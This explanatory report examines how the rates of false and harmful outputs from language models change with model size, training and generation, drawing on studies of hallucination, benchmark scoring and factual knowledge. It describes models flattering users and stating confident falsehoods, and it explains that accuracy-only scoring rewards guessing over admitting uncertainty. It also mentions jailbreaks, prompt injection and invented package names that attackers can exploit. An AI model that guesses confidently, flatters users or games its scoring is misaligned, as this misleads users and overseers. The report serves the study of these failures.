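# Unprompted false and harmful outputs of language models: how their rates change with scale, training and model generation

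## What is an unprompted failure, and how is its rate counted?

An unprompted failure is a false or harmful output that a language model produces in ordinary use, with no adversary trying to elicit it. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems for work and learning. Most of them want ordinary things, such as a fact, a summary, a draft letter or an opinion on a rash.

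Most such failures are false statements, toxic text or unsafe advice. A model makes a false statement if, asked when a small town's library opened, it confidently answers "1911" when the library opened in 1926. It produces toxic text if, asked to continue a story about a family moving house, it has a neighbour greet them with an ethnic slur. It gives unsafe advice if a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a four-year-old and it gives the adult dose. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice, overlaps with these kinds because a flattering answer can be false, unsafe or both.

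False statements are the most studied of these failures. Researchers usually call them hallucinations, meaning plausible but false or unsupported statements that the model presents as fact. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows a common division between factuality errors, which contradict what is known about the world, and faithfulness errors, which contradict a document or instruction that the user supplied. A model that summarises a contract and adds a clause the contract lacks commits a faithfulness error, even if such clauses are common. A model can also be wrong without guessing. It may confidently repeat a popular misconception it learned from its training text, and teaching it to hold back when unsure will not help much with that kind of error.

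### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, reports tests for jailbreaks separately from those for hallucination and sycophancy. It also has a separate test for prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The International AI Safety Report similarly puts fabricated information and misleading advice under "malfunctions", and crime and cyberattacks under malicious use. A user who openly asks for help with a crime also falls outside ordinary use, because that user wants the harmful output.

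Failures are harder to classify when the user is sincerely mistaken. Suppose a man with flu writes that he has found some leftover antibiotics and asks how many days they will take to kill the virus. Antibiotics do not kill viruses, so a model that answers "about five" has failed badly. The failure is unprompted because, although his wording led to it, he was not trying to trip the model up. A tester could type the same sentence as a trap, and the model could not tell the two apart. The sensible rule is to count a failure as unprompted if a sincere person might plausibly have written the prompt. OpenAI also tests questions with false premises or missing information separately from attacks. On one such set, gpt-5-thinking, the slower, reasoning version of GPT-5, held back on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for its predecessor, o3.

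### What differs between one model and another

Whether failures become rarer depends on what one changes about a model. A model's size is usually measured by its count of parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. The result is a base model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains that a base model given a question may continue with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, using example dialogues, human preferences between answers and rewards for good results. Model generations are the successive models a developer releases.

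The effect of size is easier to isolate by comparing models within one family than by comparing successive releases. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same public data in the same order. If the largest states fewer falsehoods than the smallest, size is very nearly the only possible cause. OpenAI presents gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, but the data and post-training may have changed between them along with the size. Comparisons of recent models need extra caution because, according to the International AI Safety Report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from more computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone.

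The Pythia models allow a clean comparison of sizes, but they are research base models far smaller than today's leading systems, so they show only what size does before post-training. Comparing generations shows what users received, but not why it changed. Even a real drop in errors from one release to the next may not be evidence that larger models err less.

### One table, four verdicts

Even with the same models and the same test, the failure rate depends on the denominator, the total that failures are divided by.

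The clearest example of this is closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory without documents or web search. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, each with a single short answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's outputs and sometimes makes errors) marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that declines to answer, or admits to not knowing, is an abstention.

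In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which appeared that September, the company compared two of its smaller models on this test. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52, got 22 right and got 26 wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1, got 24 right and got 75 wrong. Four rates follow from those six numbers:

| Measure | Denominator | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
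|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | right + wrong | 22 ÷ 48 = 46% | 24 ÷ 99 = 24% |
| Guessing share | wrong + abstained | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate, but its error rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, is almost three times as high. The guessing share is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. o4-mini almost always gave a wrong answer in these cases. Most tests report only accuracy, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this gives developers a reason to build models that guess.

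"Hallucination rate" can mean either the error rate or the guessing share. OpenAI's GPT-5 card uses it for the error rate on SimpleQA. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 closed-book questions behind a public leaderboard, uses it for the guessing share. The test adds a category for partly correct answers, so its formula divides wrong answers by the total of partly correct, wrong and abstained ones. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, shared the best accuracy on the test, 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That 81% applies only to the remaining 61% of questions, so GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, not 81%.

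None of the four rates is enough on its own. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named people, places and things, includes two models that each matched the reference descriptions on 38.8% of questions. One hallucinated on 30.0% and the other on 58.7%, because the first abstained far more. The error rate shows this difference and accuracy doesn't, but the error rate also rewards models for declining to answer. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, Wei and colleagues found that Haiku got 19.6% of SimpleQA questions wrong and the larger Opus 36.9%. Haiku declined three questions in four and got only 5.1% right, against 23.5% for Opus. When Opus did answer, it was right nearly twice as often as Haiku. Whether the larger model states fewer falsehoods therefore depends on whether the rate counts all questions or only those the model answered.

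A newer model can do better on one measure and worse on another. On the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), o3 had higher raw accuracy than GPT-5, but GPT-5 had higher accuracy when each model was scored only on the questions it attempted.

### Claims, responses, conversations

Real answers seldom consist of a single name or date. A reply about a medical condition may contain a dozen factual claims, so one can count either the wrong claims or the replies with at least one error. OpenAI counted both for GPT-5, with web browsing on, using prompts representative of production traffic (users' real conversations with a deployed model). According to its charts, the share of claims that were wrong fell 65%, from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, and the share of responses with at least one major error fell 78%, from 22.0% to 4.8%.

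OpenAI notes in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level rates, since most responses contain many claims. Here, though, the claim-level rate of 4.5% is almost the same as the response-level rate of 4.8%, because the claim count includes minor errors and the response count includes only major ones. Responses from gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims on average. If its wrong claims were scattered at random, nearly three in ten responses would contain an error of some size. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true share lower.

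On SimpleQA without web access, the error rate fell only from 46% for o3 to 40% for its successor, a relative drop of 13%. The successor therefore made 13%, 65% or 78% fewer errors than o3, depending on the test and the unit.

In long conversations, failures can also be counted per conversation. OpenAI's standard safety tests grade only the last reply. In the mental-health tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a deliberately difficult simulated user keeps the conversation going and graders check every reply, but the published score is still a share of replies. The share of conversations with a failure would be much larger. If one reply in 100 were unsafe and failures were independent, about 18% of twenty-reply conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply.

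The choice of prompts matters as much as the unit. Wei and colleagues kept a question for SimpleQA only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, so a model's error rate on it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users see errors. For Astra, OpenAI measured hallucinations on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and warned that the rates should not be read as production rates. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a similar warning about its safety tests. Sets like these are good at showing differences between models, but they favour newer models because they contain cases that older models got wrong and leave out many that older models got right and a newer model might get wrong.

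### Three things that could be happening

Failures may simply become less common. Some kinds of error clearly have. OpenAI points out that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unclosed, because spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns and such errors disappear with scale. The press notice for the International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. If failures are declining steadily, each larger model in a family and each new generation should fail less often on the same test, whichever denominator is used. The failure tail, meaning the failures that remain at low rates once the common ones have gone, should shrink too.

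Levelling off means that the error rate falls towards a floor above zero. A model can't work out some facts, such as a pet's birthday (OpenAI's example), from patterns in any amount of text. On such facts, making models larger should help less and less, and models from different developers should stall on the same obscure questions. Accuracy can stall while the error rate keeps falling, because a model that cannot know the birthday can still decline to name one. The strongest evidence of a floor would therefore be an error rate that stays high even after developers have trained their models to abstain.

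A measured failure rate can also stay flat because of the test itself. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions or reference answers are faulty, so a model with perfect knowledge would still appear to make mistakes. OpenAI has called its older safety tests saturated, meaning that recent models score too close to perfect for the tests to distinguish between them.

In a change of form, the counted rate falls while the remaining errors become harder to notice. For example, instead of naming the wrong capital city, a model gives one wrong figure deep in a long, otherwise correct answer. The gap between the errors users report and the errors specialists find should then widen, and checkers should disagree more often. OpenAI's human checkers and its judge model already agreed on only 75% of the claims they assessed for GPT-5, and when staff looked into the disagreements,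 the judge model had tended to catch more of the real errors. A change of form can accompany either of the other outcomes. It is also the easiest to miss, because a rate based on errors that somebody noticed falls both when errors become rarer and when they become harder to notice. Separating the two requires checking the same answers twice, once at an ordinary reader's speed and once against the sources.

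## Why do language models state falsehoods that nobody asked for?

The most developed explanation of hallucination is statistical. Pretraining pushes a model towards stating some falsehoods even if its training text contains none, and the usual tests then reward guessing. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an early version of the claim about pretraining in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues generalised the proof in 2025 and added the argument about tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised both parts for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

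### Judging statements and writing them

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. It divides all the plausible statements of some kind into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues then define a test, Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to tell valid statements from errors. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are picked at random from E.

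A base model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. The rule is to mark a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the rule marks wrongly.
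- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** compares two probabilities for the statements that the rule marks valid: how often the model writes one of them, and how often real text contains one. δ is the gap between the two.

The rule accepts an error only if the model gave that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts can't exceed the probability that the model writes an accepted error. The rule can also reject true statements. If the rejected statements make up 30% of real text, the model must write rejected statements 30% of the time, give or take δ. Very little of that 30% can be true statements, because each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and together they have at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors. Both kinds of mistake by the rule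 therefore imply errors in the model's writing, and the factor of 2 is there because each kind affects only half of the test.

For example, suppose a model has no information about a woman's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong. If the model spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. It therefore classifies all the wrong dates correctly but misclassifies the true one, which makes err_iiv one half. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

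### Calibration

The bound is only useful if δ, which measures miscalibration, is small. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements it writes with a given probability appear about that often in real text. A small δ is a weak requirement because δ measures miscalibration at only one probability threshold. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it.

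Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If δ were well above zero, the model could reduce its penalty by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together, so δ should be small in a well-trained base model. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, fit this. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the match was worse after post-training.

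A model can avoid errors if it is not calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set, but both predict new text badly, so δ is large for both. The theorem therefore applies only to base models that predict text well, and Kalai and colleagues say explicitly that hallucination is inevitable only for those models. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the bound, since a calibrated model will produce that phrase only about as often as it appears in the text.

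### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern predicts. For these, Kalai and colleagues base the bound on the singleton rate, which is the number of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples that state any such fact. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

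The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only one about that person. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the person it describes no longer appears in the corpus. The next birthday that somebody writes down is in much the same position as the removed one, so it has about a 20% chance of belonging to a person who isn't in the corpus. A calibrated model gives birthdays for such people about as often as real text does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. The errors therefore fall mainly on people who weren't in the training data, and the number of people mentioned only once is used to estimate how often such people come up.

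The full theorem's lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus some corrections. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the bound is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20.1% under these conditions, so the bound is close to the lowest rate a calibrated model can achieve. These rates assume that users ask about people in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. Users who ask mostly about obscure people will see more errors.

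The theorem holds for any procedure that turns training examples into a model, regardless of the number of parameters. A larger model can store more of the training text, but that text does not contain the missing birthdays. More text helps only if it repeats old facts faster than it adds new ones. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also deliberately remove duplicates from training text, which reduces repetition.

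One of the original bounds on hallucination weakened as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, removed this dependence on training set size without adding assumptions. They look at how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, even if it is badly calibrated, and more text alone does not prevent this.

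### Errors the bound does not cover

Some facts follow from rules. For example, a model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without ever having seen that stated. Other facts, such as the capitals of countries or Einstein's birthday, appear so often that a model has many chances to learn them. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about either kind. They say the same of references to research papers, because authors, universities and indexes usually list a paper in several places. A model that makes up paper titles must be failing for another reason, perhaps because it has too few parameters to store them all.

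Some errors come from how a model represents its input. Models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The theory also leaves out the misconceptions that a model copies from its training text, so real error rates may be well above the minimum it predicts.

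### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays it does not know can expect to get two or three right, which is enough to outscore a model that admits it does not know any of them. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

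If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a model with probability c of being correct has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × L for answering. This is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 point | 50% |
| 3 points | 75% |
| 9 points | 90% |

A model with confidence c in its answer should abstain when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds c/(1 − c). If it is 20% sure, it should abstain when a wrong answer loses more than a quarter of a point. The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.

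Scoring can also keep developers from adopting remedies that work. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who ranked versions by accuracy would reject the change. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when there is one.

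The incentive is weaker in some settings. A blind guess has a real chance of being right on a multiple-choice test, but according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), open questions reward guessing only if the model has some idea of the answer. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) mathematically models a person who compares two systems' answers and rewards the one that seems better informed. In this setup, the system that has the information can do best by reporting it truthfully, although hallucination and flattery return in some versions of the mathematical model.

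### Evidence and objections

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) was the first experimental test. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models on 10,000 film facts and varied the share that appeared only once, called the singleton rate. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the increase that the singleton rate alone would give, but it is compatible with the theory because calibration also got worse, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide, not a formula for predicting exact rates.

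The researchers also tried making calibration worse on purpose. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in T5-Small's training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The same late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, where repetition helped only if it came early. The results support the theory's main relationships, but they come from small models and artificial biographies, and the paper lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers.

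The weakest assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this would make it practically impossible for a model to discover anything. In science, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others, and a model whose plausible new ideas are right half the time makes one discovery for each falsehood. When they trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, those trained on a higher share of one-off facts correctly predicted more results that came after their training. So a developer who removes one-off facts to reduce hallucination may also make the model less able to say things that are both new and true.

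Another objection, made in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that the 2025 analysis attributes falsehoods to both missing knowledge and bad incentives without measuring how much each contributes. The objection is fair. The theorem is about pretraining and the scoring argument is about what a rational test-taker would do, so neither shows how much of a particular assistant's error rate comes from its scoring.

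*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a model has no way to detect that it lacks grounds for a statement, so better tests can't teach it when to abstain. "I don't know" would be just another learned phrase. That is true in a sense, but to abstain usefully a model only needs some internal signal that correlates with being wrong, and models seem to have one. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an admission of uncertainty the same reward as a right answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. It still got about six in ten of its attempted answers wrong, so the signal is far from reliable.

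A model can get below the error floor by abstaining or by looking facts up. If it finds a person's birthday in a database, it does not need to have learned the date. But when the search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

### What should shrink with scale

As base models grow, errors on any rule that a larger model can represent should almost disappear, as spelling mistakes largely have. Errors about facts that the training text repeats should also become less common, probably starting with the most repeated facts, as models gain the capacity to store them. On facts that appear in the training text once or never, the error rate should level off near the text's singleton rate.

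An assistant's error rate also depends on how often it abstains, which its size does not determine. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The error rate can therefore fall sharply between releases without any gain in knowledge, as the SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest. If developers keep choosing models by accuracy alone, the theory gives no reason to expect larger models to stop guessing about obscure facts.

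## Do more parameters and more data make false answers rarer?

If the theory is right, larger base models should make fewer errors about patterns and well-known facts but keep making errors about rare facts. In an early and influential test, however, larger models gave more false answers than smaller ones.

### Questions about misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, described two reasons a model can state a falsehood. The first is that it learned its training text badly. Asked for 1,241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643. Larger models learn their training text better, so they should make fewer errors of this kind. The second is that the model learned the text well but the text was wrong. For example, GPT-3 repeated the common myth that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. Lin and colleagues called errors of this second kind imitative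 falsehoods and predicted that they would become more common as models grew.

TruthfulQA tested models on 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. It graded each answer for truth and, separately, for whether it was informative. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was true but uninformative.

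The best model was the full-size GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. 21% of its answers were both true and informative, and 42% were false and informative, so about two-thirds of its informative answers were false.

Within a model family, larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", the 6.7-billion-parameter one said the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the full-size one said you would have seven years of bad luck.

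Part of this decline comes from the scoring. The smallest model's reply about the mirror counts as true only because it contains almost no information, and Lin and colleagues found that larger models gave more informative answers. But evasive answers can't explain the whole decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test. On that version, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 12% less truthful than the smallest, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

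The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions is a bigger problem. For 437 of the 817, they tested drafts on the full-size GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. Because they didn't also filter with smaller models, the full-size GPT-3 would have looked worse than smaller GPT-3 models even if size made no difference. However, larger models also did worse in model families not used for filtering, and they did better on questions with the same wording pattern but no misconception behind them. So the effect is probably real for popular misconceptions, but it is hard to tell how large it is.

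The pattern also soon stopped describing the models companies released. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer systems, including WebGPT, which searches the web, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI post-trained on human preferences. These did better, though still far worse than the human baseline, and Lin and colleagues attributed the improvement to the new mechanisms in each system. The test's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model's high score may partly reflect memorization.

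### How common inverse scaling is

Researchers call it inverse scaling when models do worse on a task as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find more cases. Entrants submitted test items for a task, an argument for why the task mattered, and graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), the prize tasks showed that a larger model can use its extra capacity to copy undesirable patterns or follow misleading signals.

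Many of these declines reversed at larger sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that accuracy on six of eleven prize tasks fell as models grew, then rose again in the largest ones. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the curve flat or U-shaped on every task that had shown inverse scaling. Trends measured up to the size of GPT-3 were therefore poor predictors of how larger models would perform.

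Some inverse scaling remains. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models, the largest being the 405-billion-parameter Llama, on five ordinary tests of reading, common sense, science and mathematics. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on 115 of 1,485 problems, or about 8%, with a range from 3.9% on a science and mathematics test to 11.3% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The paper describes the effect as very large, but it measured the effect only on those 115 problems. Larger models will do worse on some problems by chance, so a set made up only of such problems will always show a large effect. The 8% figure is more useful, and it suggests that inverse scaling is an exception on ordinary questions.

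The evidence does not show that larger models generally state more falsehoods. It also does not show that every kind of falsehood becomes rarer with size, and facts that few people write about are the hardest case.

### Rare facts

Models best learn the facts that their training text repeats. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises two 2023 studies of how this depends on model size. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of percentage points. Within the BLOOM family of open models, size accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy. Mallen and colleagues, who created the PopQA test, found that models were unreliable about less popular subjects and that looking the facts up worked where memory failed.

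Li's own study extends this to the models of 2026. He starts from the idea that a model can compress a rule but has to store each arbitrary fact. A founding year from the last five centuries takes about nine bits to store, equivalent to nine yes-or-no choices. In experiments with invented facts, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with more parameters can hold more facts.

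Li wrote 1,400 questions, many about when an institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. He used six reference models of increasing size to sort them into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 questions in each. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six could answer. Li then removed questions with ambiguous names and one with a known wrong answer, which left 1,311.

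He then tested 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and measured how much each tier's score rose for every tenfold increase in size.

| Tier | Reference model that defines it | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 points |
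| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 points |
| 7 | none | 2.2 points |

Larger models do much better on facts of intermediate difficulty. Size helps little on the easiest facts, because nearly every model already gets them right, and little on the hardest, because almost no open model is large enough to have learned them. Larger models therefore keep learning rarer facts, but at any given size some facts remain unlearned.

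Overall, a tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points to a model's score. On the fitted line, a model with 10 billion parameters scores about 40%, one with 100 billion about 56%, and one with a trillion about 72%. A 10-billion-parameter model would have to grow about 75-fold to halve the share of questions it misses, from 60% to 30%.

The test's design partly explains the straight line. Li chose reference models spread across the range of sizes and gave every tier equal weight, so the average was likely to rise steadily with the logarithm of size. But a similar relation appears on SimpleQA, which has no such tiers. Across the ten open models with published scores, size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

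Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. The total number of parameters predicted these models' scores better than the number in use at any one time, which fits the idea that facts are spread across all the parameters.

### Newer models of the same size

Smaller models have improved quickly on many tests, and some researchers estimate that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If this applied to facts, models of a fixed size would gain about 15 points a year on Li's test. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was about 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that demands more reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month.

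This is the best-supported result in Li's study. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis of an earlier version, allowing for differences between developers and between model families, leaving out the reference models, and trying two ways of scoring. The time trend stayed close to zero every time. So a small model released this year may reason much better than one from 2023, but it probably does not know more obscure facts.

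### Guessing when the facts run out

Li's score measures accuracy, so it leaves out what a model does when it lacks the answer, which varies greatly between models. Li measured the share of guesses on the three hardest tiers.

| Models | Guessing share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
| Google's smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Google's larger Gemma and Gemini models | 10–90% |
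| Anthropic's Claude models | 11% on average |
| OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 models, mini and nano | 3–4% |

Size does not explain these figures. GPT-4.1 had one of the better overall scores, 77.2%, but when it could not answer a hard question correctly, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of saying it did not know. The smallest GPT-5 models know less but almost never guess. Li's wording may have reduced guessing, since his questions about computer scientists invited models to say if they did not know the person.

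Some newer models show the opposite effect and score lower than older ones. Claude Opus rose from 51.1% in version 4 to 73.5% in 4.6, then fell to 67.6% in 4.7 and 61.9% in 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and Sonnet 3.7 declined 15%. Sonnet 4 therefore answered at most 15% of them wrongly, while Sonnet 3.7 could have been wrong about many more. Li attributes most of the fall to caution. This is likely, but his test cannot prove it, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

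GPT-4o also scored slightly lower than GPT-4 (65.4% against 68.6%), and GPT-4o mini scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo (55.4% against 62.2%). Li thinks the second drop may have occurred simply because a smaller model replaced a larger one.

### How far to trust the estimates

Li also used the fitted line in reverse to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from their scores, but this part of his work is weak. In the first version, his code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This inflated the scores of small models, which guessed more and lost more points for wrong answers. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. When they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and they warned readers not to trust the new figure either. Li replied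 that he and his coding agents had produced the study in about four days with no outside review.

The current version drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives ranges. Its range for GPT-5.5 is now 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, too wide to be much use. Models' caution also distorts the estimates. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters and Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion, a difference Li attributes to refusals, not a smaller model. The relation between size and factual knowledge is much firmer among open models, because their sizes are known.

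### Wrong subject and wrong detail

A wrong answer about a little-known person may describe somebody else, or the right person with the wrong birthplace. *KGHaluBench* tests for these errors separately. Its program picks a random person, place or thing from the public database Wikidata and prompts a model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, his place of birth and his children. The program first compares the reply with a description of the subject to check whether the model has identified the subject correctly. If it has, the program checks the three facts.

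Five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong subject in 54.75% of attempted replies, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models. The share of the three facts that were missing or wrong differed much less, at about 51.5% for the smaller models and about 27% for the larger ones.

The companies have not disclosed the sizes of the commercial models, so which ones are larger is an assumption. Meta published the sizes of its Llama 3.1 models, which allows a cleaner comparison. Between the versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, errors about the subject fell from 43.6% to 10.9% and errors of detail from 52.5% to 27.5%. The wider group showed almost the same changes, so size is probably the main cause.

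Some of the detail errors are omissions rather than falsehoods, because *KGHaluBench* counts a fact as wrong if the reply leaves it out. It also checks details only when the model got the subject right, so a small model that recognises only famous people is tested on easier details than a larger model that also recognises obscure ones. The figures therefore probably understate how much accuracy on details improves with size.

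Even so, users see different errors from the larger models. Replies with two or three wrong facts fell from 52.9% of checked replies among the small models to 19.1% among the larger ones. About 40% of the larger models' replies still had exactly one wrong fact, and these are much easier to believe than a reply about the wrong person.

### Things that do not exist

A question may also be about something that does not exist. Suppose a programmer gets the name of a software package (ready-made code that other programmers can install) slightly wrong when asking a model how to use it. The model should reply that no such package exists. If it writes instructions anyway, she may install whatever an attacker has since published under that name.

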